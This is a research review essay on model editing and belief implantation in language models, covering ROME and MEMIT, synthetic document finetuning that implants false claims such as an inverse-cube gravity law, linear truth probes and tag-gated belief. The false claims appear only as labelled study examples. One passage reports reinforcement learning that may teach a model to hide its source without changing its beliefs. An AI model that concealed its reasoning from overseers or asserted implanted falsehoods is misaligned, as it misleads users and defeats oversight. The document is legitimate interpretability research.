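The models could still predict ordinary text with the mask applied. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits had raised average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts such text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama, where editing had done less harm, the mask made predictions slightly worse.

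### What success on unseen facts can prove

The results on unseen facts are much stronger evidence than those on the training facts, because Holmov and colleagues trained the mask to favour the original answers to the training facts. A mask trained on facts about other people can't contain the information that Marie Curie discovered radium, so if the model prefers "radium" again, the information must come from the weights that remain. This counts strongly against the idea that editing wipes such facts from the whole model.

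The results don't rule out a simpler explanation for some of the successes. The 3,000 training facts had only 236 different correct answers and the 1,700 test facts had 204, so many answers probably appeared in both sets. The mask may have learned to favour common answers, such as "French" for questions about mother tongues, whoever the question is about. A name can also suggest the answer, since someone called Danielle Darrieux probably speaks French.

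The test only compares two answers, so a model that had learned nothing about either would rank the original higher about half the time. When Holmov and colleagues tried the ROME mask on ten types of fact not used to train it, the original ranked higher 77 per cent of the time in GPT-2 XL but only 59 per cent in Llama, which is not far above chance. A useful control would be to edit facts that the model had never learned and apply the same mask. If the true answers then ranked higher almost as often, the mask would mostly be producing good guesses.

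Simpler ways of removing an edit give better evidence, because they involve no training to restore the original answers. Holmov and colleagues also ranked the weights by how much the edit had changed them and set the top 30 per cent to zero. This reversed over 90 per cent of the edits. They did not put the old weights back, so the original answers must have survived without them. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered many original answers from edited models by changing only the input.

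The trained mask does not simply undo the edit. Only 18 per cent of the weights it removed in GPT-2 XL were among those ROME had changed most. It mostly removed weights that feed a few of the 1,600 numbers in the layer's output, and in one case it removed 75 per cent of the weights that feed a single number. So it seems to block the edit's effect from leaving the layer, and it removes many original weights in the process.

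It isn't surprising that the old fact survives somewhere in the model, since a ROME edit changes only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Even in that layer, the update affects only inputs that resemble one key. Earlier work cited by Holmov and colleagues had found that models can retrieve a fact by several routes, and that later layers partly compensate for a removed layer. It is harder to explain how changing one layer can override all the others.

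### Why the new answer wins

Holmov and colleagues measured how much each part of the model added to the answer's score. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the contribution rose 35-fold, from 0.13 for an original fact to 4.55 for an edited one. Attention in later layers also added far more to the edited answer than it normally adds to a true one, while the neurons in those layers behaved much as they had before the edit. In Llama, the increase at the edited layer was modest, but attention in layers 19 to 21 showed a similar surge. The mask removed the surge in both models.

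Holmov and colleagues call this *overattention*. ROME writes the new value at the token "Curie", but the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, so attention has to carry the information there. A very strong signal at "Curie" can then outweigh what the other layers contribute about radium.

The term may be slightly misleading, because a contribution can grow when the model directs more attention to the name or when the same amount of attention carries a stronger signal, and the measurement doesn't separate the two. Holmov and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that found excessive attention to edited names, so both may happen.

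An intact fact could disappear from the output in this way. Suppose that the rest of the model still gives "radium" a score of 3, and no other answers are in play. If the edit raises the score of "krypton" from 0 to 8, the probability of "radium" falls from 95 per cent to 0.7. Although Holmov and colleagues describe the old fact as suppressed, this is closer to competition. It also explains the extreme confidence of edited models. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 0.045 for original facts before editing and 0.87 for edited facts after ROME. (The corresponding figures for Llama are about 0.00002 and 0.0002. Those are so low for successful edits that they probably reflect a quirk of the measurement.)

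Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits need this mechanism by leaving the mask in place while ROME made new edits. ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that the mechanism is necessary, but that is too strong, because more than a third of the edits still worked. They also don't report the same test with a random mask of equal size, which would help show whether some of the drop came from making ROME work on a damaged layer.

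These results are only partial evidence that the old and new facts are stored separately. Removing a small part of the layer removes the new answer and spares the old one, but none of these experiments tried removing the old fact while keeping the edit, so there is no double dissociation. The editing method also determined where the new fact went. Some other methods put it in an added external memory, which makes it separate by design. Neither kind of editing shows that a model would form separate stores in ordinary training.

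### Facts that don't follow the edit

Editing a fact in a model often leaves related answers unchanged, which suggests that the edit doesn't replace the old fact. The original ROME paper notes that its edits work in only one direction. Changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" doesn't change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", which needs a separate edit. Similarly, a model edited to say that Marie Curie discovered krypton may well still complete "Radium was discovered by" with her name.

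In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) used AlphaEdit, a later relative of MEMIT, to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. When asked to name his school, the edited model was more likely to answer Ilvermorny than Hogwarts. They then asked short chains of questions, in which each answer led to the next question. One chain went from Harry Potter to his house, Gryffindor, and then to the school Gryffindor belongs to. Of 100 chains that had led to Hogwarts before the edit, 80 still did.

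They also measured how strongly each chain survived. For a chain of n questions, they multiplied the probabilities of the original answers, before and after the edit:

survival = (p′₁ × p′₂ × … × p′ₙ) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ).

If the model gave the original answers to two questions with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.8 before the edit, and 0.9 and 0.6 after it, the survival would be (0.9 × 0.6) / (1.0 × 0.8), or about 0.68. In the Harry Potter case, average survival was 0.81 for chains of two questions and 0.40 for chains of five. Longer chains have lower survival partly because a large drop in probability on any one question is enough to make the whole product small.

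This is good evidence that edits don't spread to related facts, but weaker evidence that the original fact survives. The edit didn't target "Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts", which is a fact about Gryffindor rather than Harry. Even if the edit had completely erased Harry's school, a reader of the model's answers could still infer it from his house. It's also unclear what a perfect edit should change. If Harry had gone to Ilvermorny, he might never have been in Gryffindor, or Gryffindor might have belonged to Ilvermorny.

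ROME looks better than MEMIT by this measure, at a cost. Averaged over many kinds of facts, with extra weight for short chains, the results were:

| Model | Editor | Survival of chains to the original fact | Survival of related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 0.58 | 0.86 |
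| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.48 | 0.68 |

ROME blocked more of the ways to recover the old fact, but it also damaged more of the knowledge around it. A low score in the third column may therefore reflect that damage, and is weak evidence about whether the model has learned the new fact.

### An edited model that rejects its new fact

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with much simpler questions. In one of their examples, the editor changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then had the edited model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". In another test, they asked it whether the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. These are the results for MEMIT in Qwen2.5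 7B on four standard sets of facts:

| Set of facts | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Correct on true-or-false question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |

On three of the four datasets, the word "not" often made no difference. Liu and colleagues also negated the edit itself, training the editor on "is not English". On Multi-CounterFact, the model still completed the positive sentence with the new answer 74 per cent of the time. They conclude that editing links a name to a word, such as "Darrieux" to "English", largely regardless of how the sentence relates them. This fits how ROME and MEMIT work, since both write the new value at the name.

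But the negation test, as reported, can't distinguish the old fact from a crude link between words. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" is actually true, so a model that still had the old fact might complete the sentence that way. The experimenters would have to give the same sentences to the unedited model to tell the difference, and they don't report doing so. They also say that every method collapses on every set, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 58 to 15 per cent on Wiki-CounterFact.

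The true-or-false test gives better evidence about whether the model retains the old fact. Every statement agreed with the edit, so the right answer was always "true" and guessing would score 50 per cent. On two of the sets, the edited model scored about 14 or 15 per cent, so it was rejecting most of the statements rather than just being unsure of the new fact. A surviving old fact would explain this well, but so would a general tendency to call statements false. The same doubt applies to the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity. If the old fact caused the rejections, the type of question helps determine whether the model answers from the old fact or the new one, which would be a loose form of context gating.

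### What appears when an edit wears off

If an edit leaves the old fact stored and only outweighs it, the model should return to its old answer once the edit fades. Fine-tuning on unrelated text makes many edits fade, but the model often doesn't return to the old answer.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, made 50 edits in GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and fine-tuned each edited model on web pages. They first removed any page with important words from the edited facts, so that the new text could not reteach the answers. One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple:

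| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After two passes through the new text | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

Microsoft, the original answer in one of the edits, did not come back. Across the 50 edits, the edited answer lost most of its probability to related terms, and the original answer stayed improbable. Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases the old fact.

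This is the best evidence for overwriting. Fine-tuning does not explain why the old facts were lost. Wen and Zhang also followed 100 facts that they had not edited, and the models recalled about 80 per cent of these both after the edit and after fine-tuning. If the edit had left the fact about Microsoft equally intact, that fact should usually have survived fine-tuning too.

The formula for Δ suggests another explanation. In the Curie example, the edit added (−2, 6), so it removed support for radium as well as adding support for krypton. Fine-tuning could change later layers so that the 6 no longer has an effect but the −2 still does. The model would then lose the new answer without regaining the old one, and would give a related term instead. On this view, the edit weakens the old fact by removing one layer's contribution and leaving the others. The search for v* would add to the effect,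 because the easiest way to make "Apple" more probable includes making its strongest rival less probable.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, found more mixed results across 254 combinations of models, editors and fine-tuning methods. Fine-tuning made most edits less reliable. In the worst case they single out for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, AlphaEdit's success rate in Llama 2 fell from 93 to 50 per cent. Some old answers returned. For example, after an edit from "India" to "Poland" wore off, the model gave "India" again. But when an edit from "Paris" to "Philadelphia" wore off, it gave "London". Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model often falls back on a common word of the same kind. They don't count how often each outcome occurs, so their few examples don't show which is typical.

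Edit success rates give a rough count of how often fine-tuning brought back the original answer. On the CounterFact set, an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the original one. The unedited Llama 2 met this standard by accident for 20 of 100 facts, and the model edited with AlphaEdit met it for 96. Fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered the figure to 66. The original answer had therefore become more probable again for some facts, but for far fewer than if fine-tuning had cancelled all the edits, which would have returned the figure to about 20.

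Fine-tuning only the layers that the editor had *not* touched also weakened the edits, to 72 successes out of 100. An edit can evidently fail while its own weights stay exactly as they were, because it depends on later layers to pass the new answer on. (Wen and Zhang found that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL lasted better when they trained only layers far from the edit, so this may depend on the model and the editor.)

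That allows a direct test. An experimenter who made the edit knows Δ and can subtract it from the weights after fine-tuning has removed the new answer. If the model then outputs "Microsoft", what remained of the edit was suppressing the old fact. If it still outputs "Intel", and a model fine-tuned the same way without the edit outputs "Microsoft", the old fact was lost at some point between the edit and the end of fine-tuning.

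## Does a model trained on a false principle hold it in every context?

A ROME-style edit changes one statement at a time, but a principle affects the answers to many questions. Slocum and colleagues came closest to setting a new principle against an established one. They trained language models on documents that treat false claims as settled, including a false law of gravity. The models learned the true law in pretraining and the false one afterwards, whereas a student starts with the false push rule and then learns Newton's mechanics. The reversed order has an advantage, because it leaves no doubt about which law the model learned first.

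### Forty thousand documents for one claim

Their method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), starts from a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. A language model thinks up kinds of document that such a world would contain, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, then writes thousands of them and revises each one. In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens each, with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They implanted 24 false claims, one per model, in four grades of plausibility:

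| Grade | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
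| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions as one trained on more varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere.

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, they had another model write 20 system prompts (instructions given to a model before the conversation) and kept the most persuasive one. For editing, they split the universe context into single sentences and applied AlphaEdit, the method used to make a model place Harry Potter at Ilvermorny.

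They then measured what they call *belief depth*, which has three parts. A deep belief affects answers to related questions (generality), survives challenge (robustness), and looks like ordinary knowledge in the model's internal activity. One can measure these using the model's behavior and probes of its internal activity, without deciding whether a language model really believes anything.

### Where the claims hold and where they give way

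One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. Models that had learned the claim from SDF or a system prompt usually gave answers consistent with it, though less reliably for egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and adding more rewritten versions of each sentence did not help. AlphaEdit links one subject to one object, and the researchers found that short sentences did not convey a coherent story, while longer ones made the link less clear.

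Prompting also failed when the experimenters told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. One implanted claim was that in 2022 Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights, which they actually rejected. The prompted model reverted to the true result, while the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48. The SDF models also mostly kept their implanted claims through four rounds of argument with another model, but the egregious ones again held up less well.

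In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning hardly weakened the implanted claims, and the model changed its position partway through in at most about 10 per cent of cases. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice but still chose the implanted 450°F. The model may therefore have kept the old fact, unless the training documents mentioned the lower temperature.

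Slocum and colleagues trained the models on English documents, but the models also made the false claims when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, just as often as in English.

SDF was less successful when the original model had favoured the truth more strongly. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted SDF's success, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. We would expect this if old and new knowledge compete, since stronger old knowledge is harder to outweigh. We would also expect it if SDF overwrites old knowledge but takes longer to overwrite what the model learned from many sources. Training on more documents did improve SDF's success most for the egregious claims.

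### Gravity with the wrong exponent

The false law replaces r² in Newton's formula with r³. At twice the distance, the force falls to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. The change also spreads to facts that seem to have nothing to do with exponents. For planets on circular orbits, the length of a year T grows with distance as

true law: T ∝ r^1.5, implanted law: T ∝ r².

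Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 11.9 Earth years under the true law and 27.0 under the false one. Astronomers observe 11.9. A universe context can account for some conflicts like this, but far from all of them.

After SDF, the false law affected the model's solutions to physics problems and its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the model rejected the law when asked to criticise a text.

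It may simply have complied with the request, which said that a model with some false beliefs had written the text and asked what was false. But the same request seldom overturned the more plausible claims. The SDF model for the Kansas vote answered it with a muddled objection about when an abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. Being asked for a mistake doesn't tell a model which statement is the mistaken one. In the gravity case the model must have had something else to go on, and the true law, still present in the weights, is the obvious candidate. (It could also have worked backwards from other knowledge, such as the length of Jupiter's year. The surviving knowledge would then surround the old law without including it.)

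The model may instead have been only playing along with the false law when it answered the physics problems. Slocum and colleagues examined this possibility by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true. The pretending model did well on plain questions but often gave up the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning, or when a wrong answer would cause real harm. In the harmful scenarios, SDF models kept subtle claims and claims about past events much more often than the pretending model did, so for those two kinds of claim SDF did more than make the model pretend.

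For egregious claims, unlike the others, the results don't rule out that the models are only playing along. When the experimenters showed models the full true and false accounts together and asked which was correct, neither prompted nor SDF models chose the false one at a high rate. A model that was only playing along with the inverse-cube law would do the same.

If the model does hold both laws, the effects somewhat favour competition over a gate, because they come in degrees. The model was sometimes better at spotting the falsehood when told that another model had written the text than when told that the text was its own. For one egregious claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same number of training steps, lowered agreement with the claim on open questions from 80 to 50 per cent. A sealed store should be less sensitive to such changes, unless its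 gate can open partway.

To distinguish a gate from a competition, an experimenter could put one problem about gravity in a hundred wordings, from a plain exercise to a prompt that strongly encourages doubt, and record the probabilities of "square" and "cube" each time. A gate should produce two clusters of values, one for each law, while a competition should produce many values in between. The scoring by Slocum and colleagues was poorly suited to this test because a judge decided which account each answer fitted, and they discarded the unclear answers, which may be the ones that both laws influenced.

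Removing what SDF added would not show whether the model had stored the true law separately from the false one. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, which adds new matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Removing these matrices restores the original model, including its knowledge of the true law, regardless of how the matrices and the original weights interacted when combined.

### Two truth probes that disagree

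Slocum and colleagues also used two kinds of linear probe to look for the implanted claims in the models' internal activity. They trained the standard probe to tell true from false on 200 ordinary statements, such as ones about whether a named airline is a company or a plant, and then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classed the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. With SDF, it did so for most claims, though not for the most egregious.

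The probe may be detecting which answer the model treats as true in the current conversation, which is compatible with the weights also storing a second answer. System prompts produced much the same readings, even though prompting leaves the weights unchanged and prompted models drop their claims as soon as someone challenges them. Without that comparison, the trained model's readings would suggest that the new claim had replaced the old one.

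The *adversarial* probe had a harder task. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to distinguish true claims from false ones, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining topic. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those implanted by SDF about events after the end of the training data, and three of the five about earlier events.

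Both probes can be right about the same activity. Suppose that two numbers in the activity matter. Ordinary statements differ only in the first, and implanted falsehoods also have a trace in the second. A positive score means "true":

| Statement | First number | Second number | Standard probe (first) | Adversarial probe (first − 2 × second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
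| Ordinary falsehood | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted falsehood | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The standard probe was trained without any implanted claims, so nothing in its training led it to use the second number. The adversarial probe was trained to use any difference that identified implanted claims.

If the second number means "this is false", the model has kept a mark of disbelief. But Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, since training can leave traces unrelated to truth. When they broke the adversarial probe's direction into interpretable features, they found some that respond to falsehoods and "what if" scenarios, and others that respond to things being normal or conventional. Their generated documents used words of surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may partly have detected a writing style. They included the 20 implanted truths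 to stop the probe from relying on signs of synthetic text, and without them it detected more of the claims about earlier events.

Like other probes, neither of these tests for a separate store.

### A claim that holds only behind a tag

Researchers can also deliberately tie a false claim to a particular context during training. Slocum and colleagues first put a warning at the top of every training document, saying that someone had made the document up to instil a false belief. This weakened the model's belief in only the egregious claims. They then trained a model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false account and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed that prompt, the model answered truthfully.

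They suggest that the training changed a role-playing part of the model but not its truthful part. That would be a separate store of a kind, but they didn't look for it inside the model. A simpler explanation is that the system prompt already contained the claim, so the model could predict the pretended answers from the prompt, and storing anything would have done little to reduce the loss. This can't fully explain the result, because some of the warnings on the documents also summarised the false account, and training on those documents still implanted the plausible claims.

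In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) deliberately trained a model whose beliefs would depend on context. They wanted a single model that would treat any claim inside a special tag in its system prompt as something it knew. They generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 fields, along with documents that assumed each claim was true, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to produce these documents when given the tagged claims. They then tested the model on new tagged claims, and counted it as believing a claim if its answer relied on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as the source.

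On simple questions, the model's rate of belief in unseen claims was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Beyond the first 100 claims, the rate rose by about 0.1 for every tenfold increase. These rates may be slightly too high, since the stricter count elsewhere in the paper, which excludes any mention of the prompt, is about 0.54 after 100 claims. On claims from two public collections, the stricter rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

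A model trained only on the documents gave the false answers at a rate of 0.56 even when the prompt had no tag. To confine those answers to tagged prompts, Sutradhar and Roger added to the training data ordinary requests with no tag or an irrelevant one, paired with the original model's answers. They also chose a low learning rate, because at higher ones the false claims again appeared without the tag.

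The finished model shows context gating in its behaviour. It has retained the true facts, because it returns to them when the tag is missing, but it doesn't have a second store for false ones. The false claim comes from the prompt, and the weights add only a general tendency to accept the prompt's claim when the tag is present. A model can evidently switch cleanly between two answers when it has stored only one of them.

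When challenged, the model also kept to its tagged claims less often than models trained with ordinary SDF on a single claim kept to theirs. In one test, a user twice insisted that authoritative sources said otherwise, and the model kept to the tagged claim in 47 per cent of conversations, against 0.6 per cent for the original model.

### Does the model register the claim as false?

To see whether the model was only playing along, Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, a method that translates the activity in a middle layer into the words it pushes the model towards. At the end of the tag, they counted how many of the ten strongest words were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". These are the averages over the middle layers:

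| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on this claim | False | 0.006 |
| SDF on another claim | False | 0.324 |
| Trained on tagged claims | False | 0.013 |
| Trained on tagged claims | True | 0.010 |

The original model reacted to the falsehoods, but the model trained on tagged claims did not. With a different set of false statements, the trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 falsity words when the statement was in the system prompt without a tag, and almost none when it was inside a tag. The original model averaged 1.74 without the tag and 1.46 with it. Training therefore weakened the reaction to falsehoods in the system prompt generally, and the tag removed nearly all of the rest.

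The absence of these words is still fairly weak evidence of belief. If their absence reflected conviction, the model should have kept asserting the claims with the fewest falsity words most consistently under pressure from the insistent user, but the correlation was close to zero (0.03) in the model trained only on tagged documents.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for acting on the tagged claim and never mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning. Belief rates rose, and on some tests they matched SDF. But this training rewards what the main test measures, and they warn that it may teach a model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes. In a failed run, for example, the model almost stopped writing out any reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

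Results from a larger model add to the doubt. Qwen3.6-27B, trained on tagged documents but without reinforcement learning, acted on about 90 per cent of unseen claims, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases. It was mostly following the tag explicitly.

### Is Harry Potter real?

If a model stored an implanted claim separately, learning the claim should not change its unrelated knowledge. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that SDF can change unrelated knowledge. They trained models on documents about an AI system with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself. The documents also mentioned invented companies and products. They then asked the models about things the documents never mentioned, using prompts like "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional".

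Before SDF, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, 3 per cent. Afterwards, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent. The gap between its average ratings for real and made-up things shrank from 87 points to 31, and the gap in Llama 3.3 70B from 78 to 23. Nutter and colleagues call this *reality drift*.

Real and made-up things moved closer together in the model's answers because it now called made-up things real. They also moved closer together in a linear probe's readings, but mainly because real things looked less real. Their score fell from 76 to 60 per cent, while the score for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50. Some of the change in the answers may therefore be a new readiness to say "real", and it would be going too far to say that the model now takes Harry Potter for a real person.

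The damage depends heavily on the training procedure. Putting a tag before each document and excluding the tag from the loss roughly halved the ratings, to 26 per cent for fictional things and 28 per cent for made-up ones, but it also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag, so their gravity model may have drifted less.

The timing of the training also matters. When Nutter and colleagues trained a model on the documents after pretraining but before the training that turns it into an assistant, it accepted the invented companies, but its rating for other made-up things was only 5 points higher than a control's. They also tried *grafting*, which means training the weight change on the pretrained model and then adding it to the finished assistant. In the Qwen model with the hidden habits, grafting implanted belief in the companies just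 as well and left a 70-point gap between real and made-up things. Two models can therefore learn the same false claims while one loses far more of what it knew about other things.

Sutradhar and Roger ran the same kind of test on Qwen3-8B. Ordinary SDF on a single false claim raised the average rating for invented things from 1 to 34 per cent, and training on tagged claims raised it to 12 per cent. The test questions contained no tag, so training on tagged claims should not have affected the answers, but it still changed some of the model's judgements.

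## When old and new knowledge coexist, are they kept in separate stores?

Many of the models in these experiments kept old knowledge while giving new answers, but few experiments show where they kept it. The clearest separation was in a small addition network, where some neurons carried the general rule and others carried memorised wrong answers. Language models sometimes learn the same thing several times over, which can look like separate stores.

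### One text in eight vocabularies

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested whether language models share what they learn between texts that differ only in form. They took a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and made c numbered copies of it. A token's number in copy j is

number in copy j = original number + j × 16,384,

so if "apple" is token 500 in the original (j = 0), it is token 16,884 in the next copy and token 33,268 in the one after that. They then encoded an equal share of ordinary web text in each copy. All the copies have the same grammar and facts, but to a network that starts from random weights they are like c languages with no words in common.

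A model trained on c copies of English could learn the language once and use that knowledge for every copy. Howe and Wingate call the failure to do this *compartmentalization*. In the worst case, the model learns c separate versions of the same knowledge.

They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about a billion weights. More copies led to a higher final loss at every size, and to slower learning. A model with 41.9 million weights took 5.0 times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 with eight copies as with one.

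The delay with eight copies seems to come mainly from competition for room in the weights, rather than from training on only an eighth as much text in each copy. In a smaller experiment with two copies, a model whose second copy contained random tokens learned English as quickly as one trained only on English, although it trained on half as much English. When the second copy contained real English or Russian, the model fell behind. Random tokens cause little competition because they contain so little to learn.

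The delay was also avoidable. In one run, Howe and Wingate gave all copies of each token, such as "apple", the same initial *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. The embeddings could drift apart during training, but the model still learned as quickly as with a single vocabulary. In another, they took a model that had finished training on one vocabulary, duplicated the weights tied to its tokens, and trained it for another 2 per cent of the original steps. It then did equally well with two, four or eight copies. So these networks can share knowledge between copies, but ordinary training from random weights doesn't produce this sharing.

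### Why don't the copies merge?

To test whether the models lacked only evidence that the copies match, Howe and Wingate added "translations", in which the same passage appears in two different copies. Models with 14.7 million weights soon predicted the second version almost perfectly, but this barely improved their other predictions unless there were eight copies.

When translations made up a quarter of the data or less, a model with about a billion weights had a loss 0.35 to 0.44 higher with eight copies of the vocabulary than with one. When translations made up half or more, the gap fell to between 0.19 and 0.24. With two copies, adding translations widened the gap from 0.15 to 0.24.

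A model can translate perfectly between two vocabularies without sharing what it knows across them, because translation here only means replacing each token with its counterpart. The model can learn a table of matching tokens and use it only for translation.

Other methods also worked better with more copies. Strong weight decay lowered the threshold from eight copies to six when three quarters of the data were translations. Howe and Wingate also trained some models directly to represent matching passages alike. This removed 83 to 84 per cent of the excess loss with six or eight copies, 26 per cent with four, and none with two, although comparing 512 passages at a time instead of 32 removed about 43 per cent with two. They don't settle why more copies help, but one possibility is that each additional copy takes up more room, so the model gains more by merging them.

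This is good evidence of redundancy in small models, though most of the results come from single runs. It is much weaker evidence of separate stores, because nobody removed one copy to see whether the others survived. The copies also compete for room, which shows that they use the same weights.

### The same fact as a biography and as an answer

In a further experiment, Howe and Wingate used facts about 15,000 invented people, written both as short biographies and as questions with answers. They trained models with 35 million weights and tested how many facts the models could supply when continuing a biography:

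| Training text | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions, in separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Biographies and questions, in one vocabulary | 18.8% |

Both models that trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly. If a model had stored each fact once and used it in both formats, adding questions should barely have hurt its performance. With separate vocabularies, accuracy was close to zero when a fact learned in one format was tested in the other. The model with one vocabulary did even worse on biographies, so its two formats must have interfered with each other. A network can therefore fail to share facts between two formats without keeping the formats separate.

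Howe and Wingate found something similar when they trained models with 87 to 620 million weights on English and Chinese Wikipedia. The models learned English more slowly than models trained only on English, and giving the two languages entirely separate vocabularies made little further difference. They conclude that small models keep the languages almost completely separate early in training. This conclusion may be too strong, because English and Chinese share few tokens even in an ordinary vocabulary. The larger models also had too little training to show what happens later.

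### Stored but out of reach

The large models that people use also show knowledge in one setting that they don't show in another. This could mean they have a separate store for each setting, or a single store that some questions don't reach.

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for facts that a model had probably learned in only one language by choosing Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. They wrote 384 questions about these articles and translated each question into the other 11 languages. One question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, has an article only in German. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which answered the most questions correctly overall, carried over 65.0 per cent of the facts it knew in the original language into the other languages. The rate varied from 23.5 per cent for Portuguese facts in Japanese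 to 100 per cent for German facts in Indonesian, and was generally higher between languages with the same script.

These models had the facts, because the score only counts questions they answered correctly in the original language. A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, carried over 62.3 per cent without a hint and 70.0 per cent when the prompt named the original language. Naming a language can't supply the missing fact, so the hint must have helped the model retrieve it. Adding the article's title raised the score to 75.8 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because a title can give the answer away, as "Tobias Meister" would.

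If the fact about Brad Pitt appeared only in German, the model has just one copy of it, and it fails to answer in Japanese because it doesn't reach that copy. For a fact that appears in both languages, an experimenter could edit the German version and see whether the Japanese answer changes. Goldman and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind but warn that editing methods are far from perfect.

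A model can also fail to retrieve a fact within a single language. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to the fact and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked it four questions without that text. Two were direct, such as where the band Oasis first played, and two were reversed, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

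By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. However, a model counts as having stored a fact if it succeeds at either task with the passage, but as recalling it only if it succeeds on all four questions. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would pass all four only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴).

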